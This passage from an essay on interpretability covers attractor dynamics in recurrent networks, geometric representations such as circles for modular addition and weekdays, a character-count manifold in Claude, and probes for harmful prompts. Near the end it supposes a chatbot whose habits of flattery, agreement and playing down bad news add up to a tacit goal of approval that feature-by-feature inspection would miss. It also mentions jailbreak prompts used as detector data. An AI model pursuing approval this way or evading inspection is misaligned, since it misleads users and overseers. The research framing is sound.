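Sussillo and Barak's search started from 600 states and found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each memory. Sixteen were saddles with a single unstable direction, and the other two had four unstable directions each and no obvious use. A pulse pushes the state away from one stable point and, if it is strong enough, past a saddle to another. To check this, they varied the size of one pulse from 0 to 1. As the pulse grew, the state came closer to a saddle, until it crossed over and settled at the new memory. This is good evidence that the saddle controls the switch.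 Nobody designed the network this way, and some pairs of memories had more than one saddle between them, which a designer would have had no reason to include.

Stable points like these act as discrete states. Small disturbances die away, so the memory settles back to either +1 or −1, much as a computer's circuits restore a slightly wrong voltage to a clean 0 or 1. A network can therefore be both a dynamical system and a digital one. Describing its flow doesn't rule out symbols, and may even explain how the network has them.

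But eight stable points could store either three separate bits or eight unrelated memories, a difference like the one between the two speakers in Evans's example. Each output is a weighted sum of the units' activity, so each bit can be read along some direction, but the network was trained on every combination, so its performance cannot show whether it would handle a new one. An experimenter could train the network without ever letting it reach (+1, +1, +1), then send the pulses that should take it there. If a stable point already existed at the right place, the network would have learned something about the individual bits and not only about the combinations it had reached in training.

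The distinction also affects how useful a map of the flow can be. A ten-bit memory would have 1,024 stable points and 10,240 possible one-bit changes between them, so Olah's argument about the curse of dimensionality also applies here. A dynamical analysis can begin with the whole state, but it will need to identify parts unless the memory is small.

### Slow surfaces and stored values

Other tasks require quantities that vary continuously. Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 100 units to output the average of the last two pulses it had received. After pulses of 0.4 and 0.8 it should output 0.6, and if the next pulse is −0.2 it should output 0.3. The network therefore has to store the 0.8 as well as the average, because it needs the 0.8 to calculate the next output.

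The network stored the two values as a position on a two-dimensional surface of slow points. Only two of the points were truly fixed. Elsewhere the state drifted, but the drift took about 1,000 seconds to become visible, and a typical trial lasted about 30. When a new pulse arrived, the state moved to a position that encoded the new pulse as the "latest" value and the old "latest" value as the "previous" one.

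This is more like a symbolic program than the word "flow" suggests. The network has two roles, latest and previous, and moves whatever number is in the latest role into the previous one. Sussillo and Barak tested how well they understood the process by replacing the network with a series of linear approximations, each taken at the nearest slow point. The mean squared error was 0.0067 for storing the new value and 0.074 for moving the old one. The approximation was therefore noticeably worse at moving the old value, which is the step that most resembles an operation on variables.

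Another network, with 200 units, generated waves at 51 different frequencies. It had a fixed point in the middle of each oscillation, and the linear approximation there predicted the frequency well, even though the state never came near the point. A symbolic description seems to add little here, because the network has to produce a movement and the equations describe that movement directly.

### Adding up praise and complaint

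The same method works on networks that process real text. In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues trained four kinds of recurrent network to judge whether reviews were positive or negative. They used three datasets, the largest with 500,000 Yelp reviews. These networks update their state once per word, so a fixed point is a state that the update leaves unchanged when the input is zero.

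In their main example, two or three principal components captured about 90% of the variance in the trained network's hidden states, while an untrained network's states were much more spread out. They found about 500 approximate fixed points along a single curve. Words such as "amazing" pushed the state towards one end of the curve, words such as "horrible" pushed it towards the other, and neutral words had little effect. The curve is a line attractor, a line of nearly stable states that lets a network hold a graded value. The state's position along it at the end of a review determines whether the network classifies the review as positive or negative.

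Linearising shows how long a word's effect on the network's state can last. If an update multiplies a displacement by λ, the displacement fades with a time constant of |1/ln λ| words. A λ of 0.999 gives a time constant of about 1,000 words and leaves 84% of the displacement after 175 words, the average length of a Yelp review. A λ of 0.99 leaves only 17%. In the main example, displacements along the line had a time constant of about 1,000 words, those along the next two directions had time constants of about 100, and the rest faded faster. A word has a lasting effect only if it moves the state at least partly along the slow direction. At every fixed point, positive and negative words moved the state in opposite directions along it.

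Maheswaranathan and colleagues describe the result as little more than counting positive and negative words. This explanation is satisfying and involves no constituents, but the task hardly needed any. A simple classifier that ignores word order was right on 93.4% of the Yelp reviews, and the best network was right on 95.8%. On IMDB film reviews, the simple classifier beat all four networks. The study therefore shows that networks can do without classical structure when sentence structure is nearly irrelevant, which Fodor and Pylyshyn would not have disputed.

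Maheswaranathan and colleagues suspected that a mechanism they hadn't found handled harder cases, such as "not bad". They also found that the linear approximation was off by only about 10% for a single word, but the errors accumulated over a review, and a fully linearised network classified reviews much less accurately than the original.

*How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) followed this up with an artificial task in which "extremely" strengthens the next word and "not" reverses the next four. The trained network again had a line attractor, along with directions in which the effects of "not" and "extremely" faded more quickly. The network can respond to word order, since "not" changes the effect of the words after it but not the words before it. But a signal that fades after four words doesn't track grammatical structure. In "not a film that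 anyone with any taste would call bad", it would fade before reaching "bad". A network would need some other way to record what "not" applies to, and the artificial task didn't require one.

*Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026), citing earlier work, reports that the attractors for N categories form a simplex with N − 1 dimensions, which is a line for two categories, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four. Each corner represents certainty about one category, and the points between the corners represent mixed evidence.

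### Tracking probabilities

Simplexes also appear when a network must infer something it cannot observe. In a hidden Markov process, a machine moves at random between hidden states and emits a symbol that depends on the state. An observer who sees only the symbols can work out the probability of each hidden state. These probabilities are called the observer's belief state.

Suppose the machine has two hidden states. In state 1 it prints A 90% of the time and otherwise B, and in state 2 it does the reverse. After each letter it switches state with a probability of 30%. If the observer starts by giving state 1 a probability of 0.5 and then sees an A, the probability that the machine was in state 1 when it printed the letter rises to 0.9. Allowing for a switch, the probability that the machine is now in state 1 is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.66. If the next letter is B, the same calculation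 gives 0.37. Seeing B and then A gives 0.63, so the belief state depends on the order of the letters.

The possible belief states form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. The probability of state 1 is between 0.61 and 0.69 if the last letter was A, and between 0.31 and 0.39 if it was B. Each range divides into two smaller, separate ranges depending on the letter before that, and so on. With three hidden states, the belief states are points in a triangle, and the fractal can be elaborate.

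Shai and colleagues (2024) reported that a transformer trained on the output of a hidden Markov process represents these probabilities in its activations, which contain a linear image of the fractal (a stretched or skewed copy). Weighted sums of the activations can therefore recover the probability of each hidden state. The training data contained only symbols, so the transformer would have had to work out the hidden states and their probabilities itself.

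The strength of this evidence depends on the process. In the two-state example, the probability that the next letter is A equals 0.1 + 0.8 times the probability of state 1, so any network that predicts well must have calculated the belief state by the end. The evidence is stronger if the network distinguishes two belief states that give the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions for later ones. An untrained network is also an important control. In the example, the last letter alone determines the probability to within about 0.04, so a network that only kept the last few letters could roughly reproduce the fractal.

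A belief state is a geometric object, but it is also a sum of features, with one direction for each hidden state, weighted by that state's probability. The strong linear representation hypothesis allows this. The fractal also doesn't show whether the network composes anything. Suppose the text comes from two independent machines with three hidden states each. One network could track the probabilities of all nine combinations, which takes eight independent numbers, while another could track each machine separately, which takes four. Both networks would predict equally well, but only the second would have a part for each machine.

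### Larger networks

*Theories of structure versus theories of change*, Mitchell's commentary on van Gelder's later work, compares the dispute between dynamics and computation to an older one in biology about whether structure or change comes first in explaining evolution. Mitchell argues that a full account of cognition needs both, and that the important question is how structures that process information can emerge in a dynamical system. The three-bit memory is a small example of how such structures can emerge.

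How far the approach extends is much less clear. Sussillo and Barak deliberately chose simple tasks and left open whether their method would help with problems that need many dimensions. The sentiment networks processed real text but only had to classify its sentiment. A language model has to track people, places, topics, grammar and much else at once, and low-dimensional behaviour on a single task is no evidence that its state is low-dimensional when it does all of this.

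The method also suits transformers less well than recurrent networks. A fixed point is a state that an update leaves unchanged, which assumes that the same update is applied repeatedly. In a standard transformer, each layer has its own weights, so the next layer may change a state that the previous one left unchanged. Researchers can still plot how activity changes from layer to layer, but a point where the change slows is not an attractor in Sussillo and Barak's sense.

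A transformer repeats the same computation each time it generates a token, but it can use information from every earlier position, so its state includes the whole text so far and grows with each step. It also has no natural equivalent of running with no input until it settles, because each token it produces becomes part of its next input. Researchers could instead change an activation partway through a text and see whether later activity returns to its original course. If it returned after small changes but moved to a different stable course after large ones, the model would have something like the valleys and passes of the three-bit memory.

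## Can the shape of representations explain a computation?

Sussillo and Barak studied how a network's state changes over time. Researchers can also study how the states for different inputs are arranged, such as which are close together, which are far apart, and which lie along a curve. If this arrangement explains what a network does, researchers might not need to divide its activity into separate features.

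### Meaning as position

In 1989 the philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that a representation's position in a network's activation space captures its meaning, so representations with nearby vectors have similar meanings. He later illustrated this with a space for faces, in which each axis stands for a property such as nose width, and faces that look alike are close together. Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, credit the view with explaining why people largely agree about which things are similar, and why they recognise a word faster just after seeing a related one.

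Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore called this view state-space semantics. They objected in 1992 that it defines similarity only within a single space. Two people have the same space only if its dimensions mean the same for both, and the theory was meant to avoid relying on sameness of meaning. *All at Sea in Semantic Space* (Fodor and Lepore, 1999) compares someone who knows how far Nebraska is from Guadalajara with someone who has never heard of Guadalajara. The first person's space has a dimension that the second's lacks, and the theory doesn't specify how similar their concepts of Nebraska are. The same problem arises in comparing a network that has three hidden units with one that has ten.

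Laakso and Cottrell compared the distances between representations instead of their dimensions. Suppose a network with two hidden units represents red as (0.1, 0.1), yellow as (0.4, 0.1) and blue as (0.1, 0.5). The distances are 0.3 from red to yellow, 0.4 from red to blue and 0.5 from yellow to blue. A network with three hidden units represents red, yellow and blue as (0.2, 0.2, 0.2), (0.2, 0.2, 0.8) and (0.2, 1, 0.2), and the corresponding distances are 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The two sets of distances have a correlation of 1, so the networks arrange the colours in the same way, even though their spaces have different numbers of dimensions.

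Laakso and Cottrell trained networks with three to ten hidden units to sort 627 colour samples into five categories. They then compared the distances among hidden-layer activations, which had an average correlation of 0.934 between networks of different sizes. These distances had a correlation of only about 0.23 with the distances among the inputs, so the hidden layers had not simply copied the inputs. But, as with NETtalk's clusters, some agreement was inevitable because every network had learned to produce the same five categories. Agreement also depended on how the inputs were encoded, since networks that received the light readings had a correlation of only about 0.3 with networks that received a number for each sample instead. Laakso and Cottrell attribute this low correlation to short training. Townsend (2023) extended their method to face recognition and found that the relations between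 categories of face can vary from one network to another.

Fodor and Lepore replied that this compares the wrong kind of space. The axes of a hidden layer are units, while the axes of Churchland's space for faces are properties of faces. Even if two networks had matching patterns of activity, someone would still have to show that the patterns have the same meaning. They seem to be right, because Laakso and Cottrell matched the points in two networks by the colour sample that produced them. We know what a point represents from its link to the sample, since the distances only give the arrangement of the points. Interpretability researchers can accept this, since they often know what a representation stands for and want to find out what the network does with it.

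Fodor and Lepore's other argument bears more directly on classical structure. We can work out the meanings of "brown dog" and "brown cat" from their parts only if "brown" means the same in both, and they argue that similar meanings aren't enough. Being comatose on one's deathbed is similar to being dead, but a sentence can be true of one and false of the other. This requirement is stricter than Fodor and Pylyshyn's original condition, that a word make approximately the same contribution to each phrase. It also matters less if a network corrects small differences, as Sussillo and Barak's three-bit memory does.

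### What distances leave out

Neuroscientists had a similar problem, because nobody knows which unit of a model corresponds to which neuron or point in a brain scan. *Representational Similarity Analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) describes a method that doesn't require matching them. Researchers present the same stimuli to a brain and a model, record how different each system's responses are for every pair of stimuli, and compare the two resulting tables of dissimilarities. The method generalises Laakso and Cottrell's idea to any system that responds to the stimuli.

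These tables contain a lot of information. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* points out that a linear decoder measures a representation along one direction, while the full set of distances captures what is available along every direction, if researchers first adjust for noise. Distances even preserve additive structure. For example, the vectors for "king", "man", "woman" and "queen" roughly form a parallelogram, which a researcher could reconstruct from the distances between them.

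But the distances do not show what produced the arrangement or whether anything uses it. Suppose every animal in a set of photographs is on grass and every vehicle is on a road. A network that classified the photographs by shape and one that classified them by background would both have one cluster for animals and another for vehicles. The difference would show only if the set included an exception, such as a cow on a road. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that wrongly inferring similar mechanisms from similar representations could explain contradictory findings about how closely artificial networks resemble primate vision. There are also many rival measures of similarity, and The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* notes that it is still unclear how to use any of them to understand mechanisms.

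### Adding by rotation

Geometry explains much more if researchers can also find an operation that depends on it. The clearest case is a small transformer that adds numbers modulo 113, where counting returns to 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 gives 7. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and worked out how it added the rest.

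The network places the numbers around a circle. At frequency *k*, adding 1 to a number turns it through *k*/113 of a full circle, an angle of *w* = 2π*k*/113. The network represents *a* by cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), and *b* in the same way. Its attention and MLP layers then combine them by two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

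For *k* = 14, each step is about 44.6 degrees. After removing whole turns, 100 is at 140.2 degrees and 20 is at 172.0 degrees. Their cosines are −0.768 and −0.990, and their sines are 0.640 and 0.139. The identities give a cosine of 0.672 and a sine of −0.741 for the sum, which puts it at 312.2 degrees, the same point as 7.

To choose an answer, the network gives each candidate *c* a score:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*)

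The score is 1 if *c* is the right answer and lower otherwise. One circle isn't enough, because at *k* = 14 the number 15 is only about 3 degrees from 7. The network therefore uses five frequencies and adds up the scores. If all five have equal weight, 7 easily beats 15:

| Frequency *k* | Score for 7 | Score for 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 |
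| 52 | 1 | −0.418 |
| Total | 5 | 1.395 |

Nanda and colleagues found ten directions in the MLP layer that matched the cosine and sine of the sum at the five frequencies. The matching cosine or sine explained between 93% and 98% of the variance along each direction. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output seriously hurt performance, while removing all other frequencies reduced the loss by 70%. When they removed the ten directions from the MLP layer's activity, the network did worse than guessing. These results are much stronger evidence than a match between distances because they cover the operation as well as the arrangement of the representations.

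The network memorised answers for the first 1,400 passes through the training data. It then gradually developed the rotations, but it still performed poorly on new pairs until about the 9,400th pass. Its performance improved suddenly only as training removed the memorised answers. The network was at first like Evans's speaker who had memorised separate facts and later like the one who knew the rule, but for thousands of passes it was partly like both.

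A circle can also go unnoticed if researchers put the numbers in the wrong order. Networks that multiply modulo a prime had seemed to use a messier method that involved every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that the mess came from an analysis designed for addition. Multiplication becomes addition if we replace each number with its discrete logarithm, the power to which a fixed number must be raised to produce it. Modulo 7, for example, the successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. To multiply 2 by 6, we add their positions in this list, 2 and 3, and look up the fifth number. It is 5, the remainder when 12 is divided by 7. When researchers arranged the numbers in this order, a few frequencies were again enough.

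Circles appear in more than one type of network. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric identities in an image-generating network that learned to add from pictures. However, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier findings that the number of frequencies depends on the type of network, and that changing the training settings can produce a different mechanism. The task alone therefore doesn't determine the geometry.

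### Days and months

Language models also have circular features. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that need more than one direction. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation of its axes splits it into two independent features, or into features that are never active together. Latitude and longitude can be separated if they vary independently, but the coordinates of a point on a circle can't, because knowing one leaves at most two possible values for the other.

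"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" grouped the latents of sparse autoencoders by the similarity of their directions and looked at what each group reconstructed. In GPT-2, one group placed the days of the week in order around a circle, and others did the same with the months and the years of the twentieth century. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months.

Questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" test whether models use the circles. Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 about months. Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143 right. GPT-2 also represents the days in a circle, but it answered only 8 of the questions about days correctly, about as many as it would by guessing. An orderly shape therefore doesn't guarantee that a model can calculate with it.

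In the two larger models, Engels and colleagues moved the representation of the day to the point on the circle where a different day should be, and set the rest of the activity at that word to its average. They calculated the new point from a formula instead of copying activity from another run. In early layers, this intervention changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer's activity did. They also moved the point to places that no day occupies, inside and outside the circle, and Mistral's answer corresponded to the point's angle.

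This is good evidence that the models read the day from the circle, but not that they find the answer by rotating it. A model could read "Monday" from the angle and then look up "Monday plus two" in a memorised table. These interventions do not trace the operation itself, as Nanda and colleagues did in their small network.

In another experiment, Mistral placed "very early on Monday" towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" towards Tuesday, which suggests that points between the days have a meaning. But this was in layer 30, and the day had stopped affecting the calculation at its original position by about layer 17. The experiment therefore shows that the model can represent intermediate times, but doesn't show that it calculates with them. Engels and colleagues also found few other multidimensional features they could interpret, and could not tell whether such features are rare or their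 method had missed them.

### Counting characters

The best evidence that a large language model computes with a curved representation comes from *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), which studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks. A manifold is a smooth shape such as a curve or a surface. Many texts limit each line to a fixed number of characters, so a model that predicts such text has to compute whether the next word will fit.

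The model represents the number of characters so far in the line, from 1 to 150, by a position along a twisting curve. Six dimensions capture 95% of the variation in the average activity for each count. A linear probe can predict the count very well (with an R² of 0.985), which on its own could wrongly suggest that the model stores the count along a single direction. Ten latents from a dictionary similar to a sparse autoencoder's also cover the curve. Each responds to a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 characters, and about two are active at a time.

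The curve allows the model to compare the count with the width of the line. As a simplification, suppose both are points on a circle and each character is 2 degrees. An attention head can rotate the count forwards by 10 degrees, or 5 characters, and take the dot product with the width. The dot product is greatest at a count of 45 if the width is 50, and at 75 if the width is 80. The same rotation therefore detects the approaching end of a line of any width. If the count and width were single numbers instead, their product at a count of 45 would be 2,250 for a width of 50 and 3,600 for a width of 80, so it would be larger for the line with far more room left.

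Gurnee and colleagues found heads that do something like this, each with a different offset, so together they precisely estimate the number of characters remaining. The model then represents that estimate and the length of the next word along nearly perpendicular directions, so a simple linear rule can decide whether the word fits. When the researchers replaced the activity representing the model's count with the average activity for another count, its decision to break the line changed. Removing the six dimensions had a large effect only where a new line came next.

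The ten latents and the curve describe the same representation. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the curve is simpler here, and that breaking it into latents imposes a "complexity tax" on the explanation. But they found the curve by first tracing latents in an attribution graph, after probes and patching had made little progress, so in this case geometry made the search for features more useful rather than replacing it. They also knew what quantity to plot along the curve, which would be much harder to identify for a concept that nobody can measure.

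Sinii and Balagansky (2026), in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, looked for the same representation in four openly available models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 410M. They report that size alone does not determine how well a model predicts line breaks. They also compared latents that track position with their automatically generated descriptions, and identified ways the descriptions go wrong. Someone reading only the descriptions could therefore easily miss a curve of this kind.

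### Why the arrangement needs explaining

In *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, a 2024 essay for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Mendel argues that this is a general problem for sparse autoencoders. Suppose that dictionaries left no reconstruction error and every latent had an accurate description. To test whether we understand the network, Mendel asks whether someone could use our explanation to build an activation space that works equally well. If superposition fully explained the activation space, they could place the feature directions almost anywhere, as long as the directions were nearly perpendicular or perhaps reflected how often features occur together. We could give them the exact directions, but Mendel argues that a huge table of numbers we don't understand is not an explanation.

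In the circle of days, the order of the days would be lost. If seven features are equally common and never occur together, superposition gives no reason to put Tuesday, rather than Friday, next to Monday. Seven days can be arranged around a circle in 360 ways, not counting rotations and reflections, and the models use the one that matches the calendar. Mendel's other evidence is that two-dimensional maps of latents have a rich structure, and that latents which split in larger dictionaries tend to stay near one another.

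Mendel considers three ways to fill the gap: a separate explanation for each shape, a general theory of arrangement to add to superposition, or a new theory to replace superposition. In the last case, a sparse autoencoder might find "blue" and "boat" latents because sentences about blue things and sentences about boats each form a cluster in a space organised by meaning, even if the network does not build its states from those parts.

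The argument shows that a list of labels isn't a complete explanation, but it doesn't show that networks use all the structure the list omits. Monday and Tuesday might be neighbours because people write about them in similar ways, and GPT-2's circle seems to have been little help with arithmetic. Mendel acknowledges that a powerful enough method can find structure that a model cannot use. Each pattern on a map of latents therefore needs its own intervention to test whether the model uses it, like those on the days and the character count.

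### How a circle differs from a symbol

A circle can still represent a variable with an ordinary name, such as the day of the week, and can be part of a larger computation, as the character count is in Claude. Researchers also have to find the few dimensions that contain the circle before they can see it, so they still divide the network's activity into parts.

The main difference is that operations on a circle depend on the positions of its values. In a classical machine, the shape of a basic symbol is arbitrary, so we could swap the marks for "dog" and "cat" everywhere and the rules would work as before. If we swapped the positions of Monday and Thursday on the circle, a rotation by two days would take Monday to Saturday instead of Wednesday. An ordinary computer's arithmetic also depends on the form of its numerals, but its rules apply to the digits in each numeral, and the point for 7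 on a circle has no digits. A circle can also represent graded values such as "very late on Monday", while a classical machine would need another symbol for the time of day.

Of the four conditions for classical structure, these networks come closest to meeting constant contribution. Nanda and colleagues' network puts 20 at the same place on each circle whether it is the first number or the second. In Claude, the contribution is only approximately constant, because some latents for the character count also vary with line width.

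The requirement that the whole contain its parts survives only in van Gelder's weaker, functional sense. Claude adds the vectors for the space remaining and the length of the next word, and later layers can recover both because the directions are nearly perpendicular. In the addition network, not even that is possible once only the angle for 7 is left, since 100 + 20 and 3 + 4 give the same angle. (A calculator that displays only the answer has lost the question too.)

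Items can exchange roles, but only within one variable. Any number up to 112 can be either addend, and the network handles pairs it never saw in training. But a day of the week could not take the place of a line width, and nothing in these experiments resembles a general operation that binds any item to any role.

Addition is also a weak test of whether processing responds to arrangement, because 100 + 20 and 20 + 100 have the same answer. Subtraction would be a better test, since modulo 113, 100 − 20 is 80 and 20 − 100 is 33. A network could subtract by reversing the rotation for the second number. It would then respond to arrangement, but training would have fixed the two roles in its weights, much as it fixed the places of the wheels and windows in the car detector.

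## What can interpretability achieve if representations are not symbol-like?

Nanda and colleagues explained how a network does addition, though they found nothing in it that resembles a numeral. A network can therefore be understandable without being symbolic, but some goals of interpretability require much more of a network than others.

| Aim | What it requires of the network | Is an incomplete list of features enough? |
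|---|---|---|
| Certify a model as safe by checking every feature | Every relevant state is a feature that people can read, and its meaning doesn't change with context | No |
| Explain one behaviour | The mechanism behind it is simple enough to follow | Yes, if it covers that mechanism |
| Detect a known property | Some simple function of the activity separates cases with the property from cases without it | Yes, and a list may be unnecessary |
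| Steer the model | Some change to the activity has a predictable effect | Yes, and a list may be unnecessary |
| Discover unexpected problems | Some of the activity is readable without knowing in advance what to look for | Yes, but it will miss some problems |

### Checking every feature

Elhage and colleagues suggested in *Toy Models of Superposition* that researchers might make a model safe by listing all its features and checking each one, an approach known as enumerative safety. It tries to prove that a model has no dangerous features, so it needs a complete list, because even a single unchecked feature could be dangerous. Dark matter and the gaps that feature absorption leaves in a latent's activity therefore harm this aim far more than they harm the others.

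Even a complete list of features might not be enough. The features for "user", "model" and "deceive" could all be active because the user is deceiving the model or because the model is deceiving the user. To tell these cases apart, a safety inspector would need to know how the network binds items to roles, so enumerative safety is the most classical of the five aims.

A model's goals may also be tacit, meaning that no part of the network represents them. Suppose training has given a chatbot the habits of agreeing with users' opinions, praising their work and playing down bad news. Together these habits make it pursue approval, even if no feature represents approval and each habit looks like ordinary politeness. Animals pursue reproductive success in much the same way, through many separate behaviours. Someone who examined the chatbot's features one at a time would find nothing alarming, but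 testing its behaviour might reveal the problem.

Interventions could help distinguish a represented goal from a tacit one. If a single variable represented the goal of approval, changing it should alter all three habits at once. If the goal were tacit, researchers would have to change each habit separately, and there might be others they hadn't noticed.

### Detecting harmful requests

Researchers who want to detect something specific can compare their tools directly with simpler methods. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported trying to detect harmful requests from the activity of a chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They trained their detectors on 4,046 prompts, some of which contained jailbreaks, text designed to make a model comply with a harmful request. They tested the detectors on 3,850 prompts from other sources, which included different jailbreaks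 and some harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous instruction in capital letters.

They expected detectors built from a few sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents to handle the new prompts better than an ordinary linear probe, because such detectors would have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns in the training data. Instead, the linear probe did better, scoring 0.999 on the new prompts, where 1 means that every harmful prompt ranks above every harmless one and 0.5 is guessing. A detector that used a single latent couldn't fit the training data. One that used about 20 latents could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new prompts. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

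The interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that this doesn't test whether SAEs decompose a network correctly. Even a perfect dictionary might not produce better detectors, because harmful intent could depend on many concepts at once. He is right that the failure of a 20-latent detector is weak evidence about the dictionary. But Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the SAE's full reconstruction, which didn't limit the number of latents the probe could use. With the original SAEs, using the reconstruction in place of the network's activations reduced the score by only 0.0018 on familiar kinds of prompt but by 0.048 on new ones. A perfect reconstruction would not have reduced the score, so the SAE had lost information useful for recognising harm in unfamiliar prompts.

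The problem extends beyond harmful requests. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested SAE probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as identifying front-page headlines or AI-written text. The tests included conditions in which a dictionary of meaningful concepts might be expected to help: few training examples, very unequal numbers of positive and negative examples, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement in any of them. When there was plenty of balanced data, a procedure that chose the most promising method for each task chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, which slightly lowered average performance.

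An earlier study had found a small advantage for SAE probes that used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text instead of its activation on the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their tasks, the share on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. When they let the ordinary probes use the whole text too, the share fell to 8.7%. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes this as a pattern in which promising results for SAEs kept disappearing once the researchers found a strong enough simple baseline.

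One of the failures shows how unlike a symbol a latent can be. A latent that seemed to stand for "living room" scored 0.99 at detecting the phrase in English sentences but only 0.64 when Kantamneni and colleagues translated the sentences into French. It was not active on the French phrase. Anyone who relied on the latent's label would have expected it to work in French, though its failure doesn't show that the model lacks a common representation for both languages.

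Detection can succeed without any symbol-like parts because the probe only needs a boundary between two kinds of activity. The direction it finds might mix hundreds of concepts, and the network might never use that mixture as a unit. However, the method needs labelled examples, which can be hard to get for the properties that matter most. Marks gives the example of a model whose answers reflect its own beliefs and one that tells people what they already believe. If the labellers share those people's false beliefs, their labels cannot distinguish the two models.

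He thinks interpretability could be most useful in cases like this. In an earlier experiment, he and others used SAE latents to remove the unwanted influence of gender on a classifier of biographies, without any examples labelled to isolate gender. But he acknowledges that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well, so the task was easier than it had seemed. Interpretability could plausibly help with harder cases, but this experiment is weak evidence that it would.

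### Google DeepMind's change of direction

Smith and colleagues concluded that SAEs were far from capturing a model's true concepts, and that it was unclear whether such concepts existed. They gave fundamental SAE research lower priority and moved towards other projects, such as comparing versions of a model and studying models trained to deceive. They also adopted a more pragmatic standard, under which a method should help people do something useful that can be described without mentioning interpretability, and a decent approximation of a model's computation might be enough.

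They still found SAEs useful for exploring data. An early version of their detector relied on a latent for question marks, which revealed that only the harmless training prompts contained questions. Kantamneni and colleagues discovered from a punctuation latent that the AI-written texts in one dataset tended to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space. Kantamneni and colleagues could also have found this by looking at which words most strongly activated an ordinary probe. But in practice, SAE latents often already have labels, so a researcher can notice a problem without thinking to look for it.

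Discovery doesn't require those labels to be exact, since a person can check each suggestion against the data. Marks argues more broadly that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, vague and approximate interpretability should already be useful. He accepts that people who had hoped for enumerative safety have much more reason than he does to be disappointed by the results.

### Reading the words a model could say

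Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, look for concepts without training a dictionary. For each layer, they measure how a small change in the activation vector would affect the final layer, both at the same position in the text and at later ones. They average these effects over a thousand prompts to get a matrix J. If h is the activation vector, the scores for the possible words are approximately

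W × J × h

where W is the matrix the model itself uses to turn its final vector into word scores. For example, if raising one unit's activity by 0.1 raises the score for "spider" by 0.3 in one context and by 0.1 in another, the average effect per unit of activity is 2. The highest-scoring words are those that the vector generally disposes the model to say, now or later. They call this method the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for a matrix of such effects.

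When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 questions that required an unstated intermediate step, similar replacements produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

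Because the lens can return only words, its word-like output is not evidence that the network has a vocabulary. The replacements are better evidence. Exchanging "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent, as expected if several processes use the same representation. But across 16 kinds of question, only 76 of 192 such exchanges worked, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the exchange. Exchanges worked best for countries and worst for number words. This suggests that only some of the directions make nearly the same contribution in every context.

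Gurnee and colleagues compare these representations to a global workspace. In the neuroscientific theory of that name, the brain has many specialised processes, and information becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning when it enters a workspace they share. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) discusses the separate question of whether such a workspace would make a model conscious. The lens can describe at most about 10% of the variance in the model's activity, and much of what the model does doesn't depend on that part.

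One demonstration used passages of Spanish text. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" in the workspace made the model name Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for an author who wrote in the passage's language. But the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to.

The model's character count behaved in a similar way. When the model only had to break lines at the right width, no numbers appeared in the workspace, and replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties had no effect on where the lines broke. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, number words appeared there, and the same replacement changed the answer from 46 to 65. For routine line breaking, the model seems to use the curve that Gurnee and colleagues found earlier, and it seems to use something closer to a symbol when it has to report the number or use it in an unfamiliar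 way. Language-like representations may therefore account for only a small part of what a network does, though an important part for reasoning.

The lens finds concepts but, like a list of features, doesn't show how the model relates them. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that there may be structure their method cannot detect. The lens also works only for concepts that match a single token, and its output is sometimes unintelligible.

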